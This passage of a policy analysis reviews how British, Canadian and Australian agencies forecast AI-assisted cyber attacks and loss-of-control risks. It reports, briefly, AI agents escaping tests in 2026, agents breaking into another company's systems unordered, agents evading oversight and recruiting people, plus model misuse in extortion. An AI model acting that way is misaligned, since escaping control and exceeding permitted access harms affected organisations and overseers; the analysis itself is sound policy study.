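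Planners also have to do less about a chronic risk. An acute risk comes with a scenario, scores and a list of the capabilities needed to respond. England's 38 local resilience forums, partnerships of emergency services, councils and health providers, draw on the national register when they write their own registers. The government's 2026 guide lists sample priorities for each forum. Cumbria's include protection against the loss of satellite navigation, and Gloucestershire's include cyber security, but the guide does not list AI for any forum. A forum could plan for an AI emergency, but it would have to write the scenario itself.

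CLTR also wanted the government to name the team responsible for each risk and set deadlines for reducing it. It noted that the 2020 register had short sections on what the government was doing about each risk, and that the 2023 edition dropped them. This criticism applied to the whole register, so moving AI to the acute list would not address it. The 2025 analysis did not address it either, because its AI entry gives examples of remedies but no responsible ministry or deadlines. CLTR had also asked for an assessment of chronic risks that looked 15 to 25 years ahead and included extreme ones. The AI entry discusses long-term uncertainties and covers bioweapons, which are an extreme risk, but it omits loss of control, which would have been an obvious one to include.

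The government has since narrowed the gap. Whenever officials update the register, the owner of each acute risk must now provide evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, "manifest in, interact with and exacerbate acute events". The owner of the water attack risk, for example, has to consider whether AI makes an attack more likely or more damaging. This answers CLTR's point about cyber attacks well, because owners consider AI as part of the risks it affects, and planners do not need a separate AI plan. The rule cannot help with an emergency that is not on the register, because it has no owner to assess it.

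The government usually plans for consequences that many emergencies share, which would cover some of that gap. If AI agents escaped from a laboratory and disabled a hospital's computers, the hospital would need the same paper records and spare staff as after any other computer failure. But someone would also have to stop the agents, which might be running on rented computers in several countries, and generators and stockpiles would not help with that. The Cabinet Office accepted in October that such incidents would require new expertise and capabilities, which suggests that the general preparations are not enough.

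The House of Lords Library, which prepares research for peers, says the routes to loss of control that experts have identified are theoretical, and that the likelihood and impact are uncertain. This uncertainty is the main argument against a scored entry, but the government has already published an uncertain score for another new kind of emergency. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the 2026 register puts the likelihood of a mass digital outage anywhere from 1 per cent to more than 25 per cent, and its impact anywhere from moderate to catastrophic. A very low probability would not disqualify AI either. In 2023 officials listed an accident involving a large passenger ship, although they put its chance at less than 0.2 per cent in five years.

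Officials would also have to decide whether to assess loss of control over AI as a malicious risk or as an accident or system failure. Assessments of malicious risks begin with an attacker's intent, which is hard to estimate for software. Loss of control would fit better in the second group, where officials look five years ahead and rely on data and modelling. There is little data so far, though the incidents of 2026 provide some.

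They would not have to settle whether AI could take over the world, because a reasonable worst-case scenario excludes highly unlikely versions of an event. A modest scenario might involve a few hundred agents that get out of a test and disrupt hospitals or water companies for several weeks. Someone who doubts the institute's "catastrophic, irreversible" version could still find this one worth planning for.

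Choosing a scenario that is too specific is risky. Before COVID-19, the register's pandemic scenario described an illness like influenza, and planners assumed that a plan for influenza would largely work for other respiratory diseases. In 2023 the government replaced that scenario with a more general one, although CLTR thought its numbers still relied too heavily on influenza. An AI scenario that closely copied the escapes of 2026 could similarly leave planners unprepared for a failure in an AI system that a hospital or power company had chosen to install.

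## British and Canadian cyber agencies: forecasts of AI-assisted attacks

The National Risk Register scores cyber attacks in bands so wide that AI could make an attack much more likely without changing its score. Two specialist agencies tried to be more exact. In 2024 and 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, forecast which kinds of hackers AI would help, with which tasks and by when. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (the Cyber Centre) covers AI in a broader assessment that it publishes about every two years.

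Both agencies mainly described AI as a tool, and they were right that it would speed up familiar kinds of attack before it produced new ones. They were too cautious about how soon AI could carry out several stages of an attack in a row. They were most confident about claims that are hard to test.

### Two probability scales

Both agencies tie their probability words to percentages, but not to the same ones.

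| NCSC | Probability | Cyber Centre | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–100% | Almost certainly | 90–99% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely | 75–89% |
| Likely | 55–75% | Likely | 60–74% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Roughly even chance | 40–59% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely | 25–39% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely | 10–24% |
| Remote chance | 0–5% | Almost no chance | 1–9% |

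A forecast that calls an event "unlikely" still allows about one chance in three that it will happen, so a single event can't show that the forecast was wrong. The Cyber Centre says it bases its percentages on logic and prior judgements, not statistics. In its first two assessments, it gave each term a single figure and put "almost certainly" at 100 per cent, although the term implies some doubt.

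### January 2024: who gains, and at what

On 24 January 2024, the NCSC published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, an assessment covering the next two years. It divides hackers into three groups and an attack into five tasks, then estimates how much AI would help each group with each task. It rates this help, from lowest to highest, as "minimal uplift", "moderate uplift", "uplift" or "significant uplift".

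| Task | Most capable states | Other capable states, firms selling to states, organised criminals | Novice criminals, hackers for hire, hacktivists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching a target | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Deceiving people and obtaining passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from a low base |
| Making malicious software | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
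| Moving through a network after breaking in | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Stealing data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

A chatbot greatly helps a novice who writes poor English, because it removes the spelling and grammar mistakes that often reveal that an email is fraudulent. It helps an intelligence service with fluent writers less. But a novice who tricks a hospital receptionist into giving up a password still has to get from the receptionist's computer to the patient records, and the NCSC expected AI to be no help with that. The agency therefore predicted that novices would break into more accounts and devices, but not that they would do as much damage as experts.

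In the row on malicious software, the middle group gains least. Novices start with almost nothing, so even a mediocre program helps them, while experienced criminals can already write better ones. The NCSC thought the most capable states might own enough malicious software to train a specialised AI model. The table lists their gain as a "realistic possibility", which is the chance that they would gain something, while the other entries describe how much a group would gain.

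The agency judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks. It thought it "highly likely" that only attackers with good training data, expertise and money could use AI in more sophisticated ways, and "unlikely" that anyone would manage the more advanced uses before 2025. AI would "likely" contribute to ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment.

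The NCSC gave several reasons for this caution. Finding software flaws and moving through networks still depended on human experts, and good training data was scarce. Defenders would also use AI, though the agency said it did not know how much this would help. The analysts also assumed there would be no major breakthrough in AI. They wanted to keep this assumption under review because a breakthrough could affect malware and the discovery of unknown flaws.

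The agency deliberately left attacks on AI systems out of its 2024 forecast, so the omission does not show that it thought those systems were safe.

### May 2025: software flaws

In 2024 the agency wrote that AI would mainly help attackers deceive people. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, issued on 7 May 2025, it instead judged that the most significant development would "highly likely" be AI that helped to find and exploit flaws in software.

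When a company publishes a fix for its software, it also reveals that older copies have a weakness, and attackers race to use it before everybody has updated. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote that the gap between the announcement of a flaw and its first use by attackers had shrunk to days, and that AI would "almost certainly" shorten it further. The agency expected AI to help defenders too, but saw only a "remote chance" that all of them would have it by 2027. It therefore expected a "digital divide" between organisations that kept up and a large number that did not. It was particularly concerned about the machinery that runs essential services, some of which is poorly protected.

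The NCSC's new forecast was more alarming about skilled attackers than its 2024 forecast. The agency judged it "highly likely" that AI would improve their ability to find flaws that nobody else knew about, and it expected criminals to sell AI tools to less skilled customers. The NCSC did not update its table, so readers can't compare the two forecasts task by task.

This time the NCSC also discussed attacks on AI itself. As companies connect AI to their data and machinery, an attacker who takes over the AI may reach everything connected to it. The NCSC partly blamed AI developers, who might put rapid releases ahead of security in "the rush to provide a market-leading AI model". This is the vulnerability framing, but it describes a race between companies, whereas the American assessments described a race between countries.

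The forecast's most testable claim is that "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" were "unlikely to 2027" and that skilled people would need to remain involved. This claim is not among the six key judgements at the front. Five of those six contain the words "almost certainly", and most are too general to be proved wrong, such as the judgement that poor security would give capable attackers more opportunity to misuse AI. The agency also warned that "technical surprise is likely", which acknowledged how fast the subject was changing but did not tell readers what to prepare for.

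### Canada, 2018 to 2024

The Cyber Centre opened in October 2018 and published its first assessment that year. The *National Cyber Threat Assessment 2018* does not discuss AI. The propaganda it describes came from "troll farms", whose paid staff posted comments by hand, and from networks of automated accounts.

Canada's *National Cyber Threat Assessment 2020*, which looked ahead to 2022, gave AI a minor role. The Cyber Centre listed it with cloud computing and internet-connected devices as a technology behind everyday activities, and named it among the industries where spies were stealing Canadian companies' secrets. It wrote that deepfakes added uncertainty and confusion for the targets of disinformation, but gave no probability for their use. Scott Jones, then head of the centre, wrote that he had challenged his analysts "to be bold and make predictions". They often compared their new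 judgements with those of 2018, and mostly reported that the earlier ones had been right.

The *National Cyber Threat Assessment 2023-2024* uses information up to 4 October 2022, eight weeks before the release of ChatGPT. Of the four editions, it has the fullest account of how AI systems can themselves be attacked. It explains that attackers could change a picture of a porcupine fish so slightly that people would hardly notice, yet an image-recognition program would identify it as a grizzly bear. A criminal might use the same trick to get malicious software past a security program. Attackers could also question a medical model in ways that revealed whose health records it was trained on. James Clapper gave a less detailed version of this warning in 2016.

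In the same edition, the Cyber Centre reported that text generators could already produce writing "nearly indecipherable" from genuine text. It discussed this ability in relation to propaganda but not fraudulent emails or computer code, two uses that both agencies soon emphasised. It also judged that the most immediate illicit use of deepfakes was "almost certainly" against women, in sexual images made without their consent, a harm that the American assessments rarely mention.

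The *National Cyber Threat Assessment 2025-2026*, released on 30 October 2024, listed AI first among five trends. The Cyber Centre wrote that AI was "almost certainly lowering the barriers to entry" and improving the quality, scale and precision of attacks. It judged that states and criminals were "almost certainly" using language models to deceive people, and that foreign intelligence services were "very likely" using AI to find patterns in the huge quantities of data they collect and to plan further hacking. It forecast that over the next two years skilled hackers would "almost certainly attempt" to misuse AI in new ways, including by automating parts of an attack.

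The Canadian assessment covers influence campaigns, which the NCSC excluded from its 2025 forecast. It names China, Russia, Iran and, unusually for a Western government, Israel among the countries that had reportedly used AI-generated fakes. The analysts thought fakes were more likely to spread if they reinforced an existing quarrel, filled a gap in the news, came from a trusted source or appeared when there was little time to check them.

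A chart in this edition shows publicly reported incidents of harm or near harm from generative AI rising from 36 in 2022 to 107 in 2023, with 138 expected for 2024. The chart is weak evidence about hacking because it counts harm of every kind and depends on what journalists and others choose to report. The section on AI no longer explains how attackers can deceive machine learning, although such attacks were becoming more common. Elsewhere, the analysts wrote that AI laboratories had "very likely" become more prominent targets.

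### What happened in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 the American AI company Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its model Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and government bodies, and to threaten to publish it unless they paid. Claude helped at nearly every stage, including by studying the stolen financial records and suggesting how much each victim could pay. This is probably the extortion campaign that Tulsi Gabbard mentioned to the US Senate the following March.

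That November, Anthropic reported a larger operation, which it attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude against about thirty organisations and broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main decisions. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work, which the company considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

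Only Anthropic could see everything its model had done, so nobody else could check all the details. The company also sells AI and campaigns to draw attention to the technology's dangers, which may have influenced how it presented the cases. But a company gains little from announcing that criminals and spies have used its product.

In April 2026 Anthropic released a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software. It restricted access because of what it called a leap in the model's hacking ability. Two months later the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the existing trend. The evidence was less clear on how much better the model was than earlier ones at finding flaws.

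That October, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security reported a much wider campaign in its *Cyber threat bulletin* (2026). It said that Storm-0940, a group Microsoft has linked to China, had used AI agents against hundreds of organisations. In some cases, the attackers went from choosing a target to capturing powerful accounts in its cloud systems in less than three hours.

On 30 November the Canadian government announced that it had found intruders in its networks over the previous weeks. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Statement from the Office of the Chief Information Officer* (2026) appears to attribute the activity to malicious actors "using AI-enabled tools". Two days later, SecurityWeek's *Canada Confirms Government Data Stolen in Cyberattack* (2026) reported that a breach of government networks had affected about 125,000 documents. Neither source established how much the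 AI contributed or whether the intruders would have failed without it.

### Which forecasts held

| Forecast | Stated probability | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps attackers analyse stolen data (NCSC, 2024) | Almost certain | Held |
| Advanced uses of AI before 2025 (NCSC, 2024) | Unlikely | Held, though such uses appeared within months |
| Little or no help with moving through networks (NCSC, 2024) | None given | Too cautious |
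| Skilled hackers try to automate parts of an attack (Cyber Centre, 2024) | Almost certain | Held, but easy to meet |
| Software flaws are where AI matters most (NCSC, 2025) | Highly likely | Held so far |
| Fully automated advanced attacks by 2027 (NCSC, 2025) | Unlikely | No clear case by hackers, but close |
| Attacks become more frequent and intense (NCSC, 2025) | Almost certain | Hard to test |
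| Technical surprise (NCSC, 2025) | Likely | Too vague to fail |

The extortion case closely matches the NCSC's first forecast, that attackers would use AI to analyse stolen data faster and make their attacks more damaging. It also shows where the agency's 2024 table was too cautious. The NCSC had expected AI to give organised criminals minimal help with making malicious software and moving through networks, and novices no help with moving through networks, but one criminal used AI for both tasks. A single case does not prove that the table was wrong about most criminals, and it is weaker evidence about novices because Anthropic described this criminal as sophisticated.

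The structure of the table contributed to the error. The table divides an attack into tasks and estimates AI's help with each one, which is a sensible way to apply the tool framing, but it has no row for the gain from joining the tasks together. Attacks take time partly because people have to read the results of one task, decide what to do next and repeat this for every victim. An AI agent can do much of that work. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security made this point about Storm-0940, where the new element was the ability to link existing techniques and repeat them across many targets.

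The Mythos evidence supports the agency's decision in 2025 to shift its emphasis to software flaws. It also suggests that the agency was right to name a breakthrough in AI as the thing most likely to upset its earlier forecast, although the period that forecast covered had ended by April 2026. The 2025 analysts expected only the most capable states to use AI's "full potential" in the near term, but a private company built the model. That does not mean criminals could use it.

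The forecast about full automation is the hardest to judge. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security wrote in October 2026 that attacks were "not yet fully autonomous", because people still chose the targets, set the objectives and oversaw the operation. By that definition, the British forecast had held. But the definition would also exclude an attack in which a person only picked a list of targets and left the rest to software, so the forecast could hold despite almost any amount of automation. Whether an attack is fully autonomous matters less to the targeted organisation than how long it has to respond, which may be three hours.

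Both agencies forecast what hostile people would do with AI. Neither gave a probability for an attack that no hostile person had ordered, such as the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test.

In 2024 the NCSC suggested that more numerous, complex and damaging operations would indicate that attackers were using AI effectively. The number of attacks is a poor test of this, because attacks were increasing anyway. Canadian ransomware cases known to the Cyber Centre grew by an average of 26 per cent a year from 2021, before criminals made much use of generative AI. To isolate the effect of AI, the agencies would need to compare attackers who use it with those who do not, and neither has published such a comparison.

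The agencies may have underestimated what AI could do while overestimating how quickly attackers would take advantage of it. In late 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that AI was helping software companies find and fix far more flaws, but that experts had not yet observed a matching rise in attackers' use of such flaws.

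### Revised warnings

The Canadian agency has changed its tone more than its formal judgement. Its assessments had appeared every second autumn since 2018, but the latest one it cited in *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks*, on 21 November 2026, was still the 2024 edition. It repeated the 2024 sentence about lower barriers to entry and added new evidence that people had copied the AI software used by Storm-0940 more than 12,000 times before its developer stopped sharing the code. This shows that the software is easy to obtain, but not how many of the people who copied it could use it to break into anything.

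In the October bulletin, the agency made a new forecast that AI-assisted attacks would "likely" become more targeted and harder to detect. At the time, many were still noisy enough for skilled defenders to notice. Readers could check the forecast if the agency published how long intruders remained undetected, though those figures would omit attacks that nobody ever detected.

The NCSC has published a further assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, with projections to 2028. *The impact of AI on cyber threat*, a chapter in its 2026 annual review, still presents AI as a tool for hostile actors. The agency wrote that these actors' goals are unlikely to change fundamentally, but that AI is "highly likely" to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their work. By contrast, the American intelligence agencies did not mention AI in the cyber section of their 2026 assessment.

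Warnings about timing became much more urgent. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said that AI would transform both attack and defence, adding, "The timeline is not years, it is months". Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, repeated the message when he launched the annual review on 3 November. Martin reported that Horne warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. Horne stressed that AI allowed attackers to find and use old weaknesses on a once unimaginable scale, but had not created new ways to attack.

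The headline of the agency's press release, *Cyber chief*, gave a different timescale, "within two years", for AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure. By some definitions, such attacks had already begun elsewhere. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security had warned in September that attackers were using AI to find and attack industrial control systems, in a campaign that affected energy, water and food businesses. A useful forecast would specify how serious an attack had to be to count, and whether AI had to run it or only assist.

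On 1 December the NCSC announced *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability*. *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, a report by the news desk of the technology company KBY Technologies, explains that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute. The test contained no deliberately planted flaw, so the models had to find their own way in. A test environment is still easier to attack than a well-defended company, where staff may notice and respond. Even so, the NCSC now wanted organisations to fix known flaws within hours, whereas in May 2025 it had warned that they had only days.

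## The yearly threat speeches of MI5 and Australia's ASIO

Domestic security services rarely publish forecasts as formal as those of the cyber agencies. Instead, the heads of Britain's MI5 and the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO), which deal with spies and terrorists, each give a public speech about once a year. Both have mostly described AI as a tool for hostile people. But in October 2025 MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, said that AI systems might one day escape human control, and in 2026 he described AI as an actor that could out-think people.

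### One agency's voice

Each speech is an official account of the agency's views, because the director speaks for the agency, draws on its secret intelligence and officially publishes the text. Mike Burgess, ASIO's director-general, calls his speech the Annual Threat Assessment. MI5's Ken McCallum described his as "our annual public update" in *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update* (2022).

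The yearly threat speech is a recent custom in Australia. ASIO's heads rarely spoke outside closed briefings before Burgess's first address in 2020, according to *Many, varied audiences for ASIO's Annual Threat Assessment* (2026) in The Strategist, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank.

Many agencies work on the wording of the American assessment, but the head of MI5 or ASIO can make a statement in a speech that no other agency would have proposed. The risk is that nobody outside the service has to agree with the statement.

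A speech also mixes the agency's judgements with the director's own opinions. In *ASIO Annual Threat Assessment 2025*, Burgess (2025) used "ASIO assesses" for the judgement that the second half of the decade would probably bring more security surprises than the first, but elsewhere wrote "I remain concerned". He also used "likely" and "almost certainly" without giving percentages, so a listener cannot tell whether he meant the same thing by them as an American analyst would.

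Besides assessing threats, Burgess has used the speech to threaten foreign spies with exposure, advertise jobs and advise journalists on how to report the news. The newsletter International Intrigue suggested in *Australia's spooks just dropped an explosive annual 'Threat Assessment'* that spy chiefs speak in public partly to strengthen their agencies' "social licence to operate", meaning public acceptance of their powers. A warning about AI may serve that purpose even if it is sincere.

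### Australia: an outlook to 2030

In February 2025, Burgess claimed several earlier successes for ASIO's forecasters, listing their warnings about racist extremism, the radicalisation of young people, conspiracy theories, the withdrawal from Afghanistan and political violence, but none about AI. The main theme of Burgess (2024) was that threats to Australia's way of life, by which he meant espionage and foreign interference, had overtaken terrorism as the country's principal security concern.

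The 2025 speech was the first to concentrate on the future. Burgess declassified parts of ASIO's security outlook to 2030, which a "Futures Team" had prepared from secret intelligence, public information and interviews with experts. He compared the work to studying the climate instead of forecasting a particular storm. This is a reasonable way to look five years ahead, but the results are hard to check because no single event would show that the team had misjudged a trend.

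AI comes up three times in the speech. Burgess expected it to help foreign intelligence services, particularly by letting them analyse the growing amount of personal data that people leave online. He gave no example, but a service looking to recruit someone inside a defence company might use AI to search thousands of profiles for employees with debts or grievances. He also expected AI to "enable disinformation and deep fakes" that would erode trust in institutions. Both statements use the tool framing. The second was a safe prediction, because American and Canadian agencies had already reported AI-generated propaganda.

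The third mention is harder to classify because it combines the tool framing with a mild form of autonomous risk. Burgess said that "AI-fuelled algorithms" would make it easier for extremist material to find "vulnerable adolescent minds". He pointed out that a generation that had grown up online was reaching the age at which people are vulnerable to radicalisation. Most of ASIO's investigations of minors begin when they are about 15. An extremist makes the video, but a social media company's software selects which teenagers see it, and the extremist may not know who they are. The software may only be doing what it was built to do, which is to keep people watching. Burgess presented this as the expected outcome if technology "continues its current trajectory".

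The 2025 speech does not discuss AI systems that escape control, and one reason may be legal. Burgess organised his outlook around the seven kinds of threat that the ASIO Act lets the organisation investigate: espionage, foreign interference, politically motivated violence, communal violence, sabotage, attacks on the defence system and serious threats to border integrity. An AI system that shut down a power grid by itself would do the same damage as a saboteur, but sabotage normally implies that somebody intended it.

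The trade publication InnovationAus still led with AI. Riley's *ASIO chief warns AI tech is accelerating security challenges* reported Burgess's view that technology, from AI to encryption, would make the next five years more dangerous than the last, but his sentence about acceleration referred to technology in general. Scoop's hostile commentary, *Gloominess And Magical Thinking*, ignored the technology and mocked Burgess for complaining about misinformation when, it argued, ASIO specialised in it.

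Burgess gave his seventh assessment on 24 June 2026, six months after an attack on a Jewish event at Bondi Beach killed 15 people. The official summary, the National Intelligence Community's *Director-General of Security Annual Threat Assessment 2026* (2026), lists terrorism, sabotage, espionage and foreign interference but does not mention AI. The press focused on similar subjects. Jose's *Australia's security environment degrading, spy chief warns* (2026) listed autocratic regimes, hackers and antisemitic extremists.

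AI may have been less prominent in the 2026 speech because of the kind of terrorism Burgess described. Xinhua's *Australia facing unprecedented number of terror threats* (2026) quotes him as saying that radicalised individuals were turning from sophisticated plans to "low-capability attacks with little or no warning". A knife attacker has little need for a chatbot's help with chemistry. AI might still have influenced what the attacker read beforehand, as Burgess had said of algorithms in 2025.

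That week the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies also warned that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its use by attackers. The Strategist's *Five Eyes, ASIO warnings are not separate. Nor should our response be* treated this warning and Burgess's as one, because AI could help attackers use the access to essential services that he had described. In one case he had reported, a foreign state's hackers had broken into an infrastructure company's network and were mapping it so that they could cripple it later. The connection is plausible, but the article does not report Burgess saying that AI had helped them.

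### Britain: from encryption to autonomous systems

MI5's earlier updates focused on other subjects. The introduction to *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update 2021* lists hostile states, terrorism, Afghanistan and encryption. In 2022 the main subjects were terrorism, Russia, China and Iran. McCallum saw new technology more as something that foreign powers wanted to steal. At an event with his Five Eyes counterparts at Stanford University in October 2023, he warned of "massive amounts" of covert activity aimed at British researchers and start-ups, according to Research Professional News' *Security agency's work is increasingly focused on protecting UK research and innovation*. This is close to the competition framing. techUK's *MI5 Director General gives latest threat update* (2024) reported that his main concern a year later was that terrorism and the actions of autocratic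 states had combined to create Britain's most complex threat environment ever.

The speech of 16 October 2025 was also mostly about terrorism and hostile states. McCallum said the number of people MI5 was investigating for activity on behalf of foreign states had risen 35 per cent in a year, and he reported more than twenty potentially lethal plots backed by Iran. He came to AI near the end, calling it "one last risk I can't ignore".

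In *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025*, McCallum (2025) said that would-be terrorists were already trying to use AI for propaganda, weapons research and studying their targets, while states used it to manipulate elections and improve their cyber attacks. He also said that AI benefited MI5, whose officers had software that could search a large collection of images for one containing a gun, or search suspects' messages for a phrase that revealed an assassination plot.

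He then turned from human threats to AI. He said MI5 needed to "scope out the next frontier" while also dealing with "today's threats". By this he meant dangers that might one day come from AI systems that act on their own and "may evade human oversight and control".

This is loss of control, the more serious form of the autonomous-risk framing. The British government's *Chronic risks analysis*, published three months earlier, did not cover it.

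McCallum presented the danger as possible, without saying that it was present or that he expected it. He called the risks "potential" and "future", and said the systems "may" evade control. He gave no date or probability and described no incident. He contrasted these risks with the threats MI5 faced at the time, so a listener could not reasonably conclude that MI5 had found an AI system acting against Britain.

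He also said he would choose his words carefully because of the danger of "hype and scare-mongering". He said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios" and called himself, on the whole, a "tech optimist". His main argument was that AI "may never 'mean' us harm", but that it would be "reckless to ignore the potential for it to cause harm".

That last point departs from the usual practice of judging a threat by an actor's intent and capability. McCallum was arguing that a security service should prepare for something capable of harm even if it has no intent. The argument is sound, since governments prepare for floods, which have no intent either, but it does not show that MI5 in particular should do the preparing.

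He said the public would expect MI5, GCHQ and the AI Security Institute to be "thinking deeply, today" about what defending the country might involve in future, and ended the passage with "We're on the case." He named no team, budget or method for this work. The searches of images and messages were part of MI5's ordinary investigations and were unrelated to autonomous AI.

### Reactions in 2025, and whether this was MI5's business

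Most reporters treated the passage on AI as a minor part of the speech. Reuters' *UK facing growing threat from Russia, Iran, and terrorists, MI5 chief says* (2025) led with states and terrorism. The BBC's *MI5 operating in new era of terror and state threats, says chief* mentioned AI briefly, after a section about false evidence MI5 had given to three courts.

The Independent (2025) gave the remarks more prominence, reporting that British spies had "begun work on tackling the potential risk posed by rogue" AI. It also quoted McCallum's words about Hollywood and scaremongering, which showed readers how cautious he had been. But "rogue" was not his word, and "tackling" suggests more than the thinking he had described.

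An older objection to such speeches also applies to these remarks. *Spook season with McCallum* (2024), an editorial in the left-wing daily Morning Star, responded to McCallum's 2024 speech, which was not about AI. It urged readers to be suspicious when unelected officials make "politically charged speeches", and complained that people treat these speeches as neutral and that the evidence behind them is always too sensitive to share. MI5 has given false evidence to the courts, which strengthens this complaint.

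Secrecy is a poor excuse, though, for offering no evidence about autonomous AI. Most of the relevant experiments take place in companies and universities, and many of the results are public. McCallum cited none of them, so his audience had to rely on the authority of his office for a claim about computer science, a field MI5 is not known for.

There is a stronger case against MI5's involvement. Its officers are skilled at recruiting informants, intercepting messages and working out what hostile people want, but these skills don't help them explain why a program behaves unexpectedly. The AI Security Institute is better equipped for the technical work. Securitisation also raises the usual worry that outside scientists may find it harder to check what the government knows if a secret service takes charge of a problem.

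The Security Service Act 1989 makes MI5 responsible for protecting national security, in particular against dangers such as espionage, terrorism and sabotage. The words "in particular" mean that its role can also cover other dangers, whereas ASIO works from a fixed list of threats.

MI5 may also have relevant experience. In the same speech, McCallum described how Russian intelligence services, having lost many of their officers in Europe, find helpers on social media, instruct them through encrypted apps and pay them in cryptocurrency. An AI system could hire people in much the same way to act in the physical world, and they might never learn who had employed them. In September 2026 the British government reported that some AI agents had tried to persuade people to act for them. MI5 is better placed than a testing laboratory to find such helpers, so it should have a supporting role while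 others deal with the AI itself.

### 2026: "smarter than we are"

In 2025 McCallum said only that would-be terrorists were trying to use AI. He said much more about AI on 13 October 2026, the day after the Cabinet Office promised new defences against loss of control. According to *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026), MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack, and AI-enabled drones added "a new twist". McCallum worried most that AI might help terrorists make existing biological weapons or even create new pathogens, though this had not yet happened.

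McCallum then described AI as dangerous even if no one misuses it. Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) summarised this as "a risk in itself". He said human history had given people "no experience of facing an actor which is smarter than we are".

Calling AI an "actor" implies that an AI system can be one, which is disputed. McCallum avoided the question in 2025 by speaking of systems that might cause harm without meaning to. In 2026 he put AI in the same category as the states and terrorists in the rest of his speech.

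The new sentence is more dramatic than the old one but less precise. It would be true even if no such actor ever appeared, and it does not describe what a very intelligent system might do. The 2025 wording about evading oversight better described that summer's incidents, in which AI agents had broken out of tests, because an agent can get past a badly designed barrier without being cleverer than people.

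| Speech | Statement about AI | Framing | Present, expected or possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIO, February 2025 | It helps foreign spies | Tool | Expected by 2030 |
| ASIO, February 2025 | It produces fakes that erode trust | Tool | Expected by 2030 |
| ASIO, February 2025 | Algorithms bring extremist material to teenagers | Tool, with mild autonomous risk | Expected if current trends continue |
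| MI5, October 2025 | Terrorists and states use it | Tool | Present |
| MI5, October 2025 | Autonomous systems evade human control | Autonomous risk | Possible |
| MI5, October 2026 | Terrorists use it to plan attacks | Tool | Present |
| MI5, October 2026 | It makes drones more dangerous | Weapon | Present |
| MI5, October 2026 | Terrorists use it to make biological weapons | Tool | Possible |
| MI5, October 2026 | People face an actor smarter than they are | Autonomous risk | Possible, with no date |

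McCallum also announced the AI Threat Assessment Centre, having announced no such organisation in 2025. Constantin reported that the Centre is part of MI5 and brings in specialists from the National Cyber Security Centre, the AI Security Institute and the National Crime Agency. Its task is to "separate the bluster from the realities". McCallum said it would give the government "a single version of the truth", so that departments would not offer ministers competing views.

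This moves British assessments of AI closer to the American practice of having agencies agree on one text. It should help a minister who would otherwise hear one estimate of the bioweapon risk from the police and another from scientists. But experts disagree widely about loss of control, and a single version could hide this from the people who most need to know it. The centre would be more useful if it reported disagreements as well as its own view. Being inside MI5 also gives it a reason to look first for hostile people, as the rest of MI5 does.

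### Reactions in 2026

Headlines now featured AI, including CNN's *UK in 'new era of national security' as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026) and Khanna's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026). McCallum had used "supercharging" to describe the cyber contest "between attackers and defenders", which is more balanced than CNN's headline because defenders gain too.

Scientists were more cautious about biological weapons. According to Constantin, Filippa Lentzos of King's College London told the Guardian that well-resourced groups and states were a more immediate concern than individuals. She said AI "amplifies expertise that is already there". An attacker would still need materials, equipment, practical skill and a way to spread the disease, which is close to what RAND's researchers had concluded in 2024. McCallum's concern is compatible with this objection, since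 he was naming the misuse he feared most, not the one he thought most likely. But the objection suggests the centre should examine states as carefully as it does terrorists.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5's Warning on a 'New Era' of Security Threats* (2026) gives the views of Farah Pandith, an expert on extremism. She welcomed the attention to AI and the new centre, but her reasons concerned "bad actors". She gave the example of a video with an AI-generated newsreader in a helmet and combat fatigues, which Islamic State supporters made after the 2024 attack on a Moscow concert hall. Her main criticism was that McCallum had made only passing references to the algorithms that draw young people into extremism. Burgess had included that danger in his outlook twenty months earlier.

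Adler (2026), in *MI5 is woefully underprepared for the next foreign terror threat*, complained that the speech "read like the script of a spy movie". McCallum had tried to prevent that reaction in 2025 with his remark about Hollywood. But the passages Adler picked out were about terrorists using AI, drones and biological weapons, not about machines that might out-think people.

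## Intelligence reports of Estonia, Norway, Denmark and the Netherlands

By October 2026 the head of MI5 was describing AI as an actor, but the intelligence services of Estonia, Norway, Denmark and the Netherlands have more often written about it as something that belongs to another state, usually China. All four countries publish long annual reports that focus mainly on Russia and China. The most original passage on AI comes from Estonia's foreign intelligence service, which in 2026 questioned a Chinese chatbot about Estonia and the war in Ukraine and printed some of its answers.

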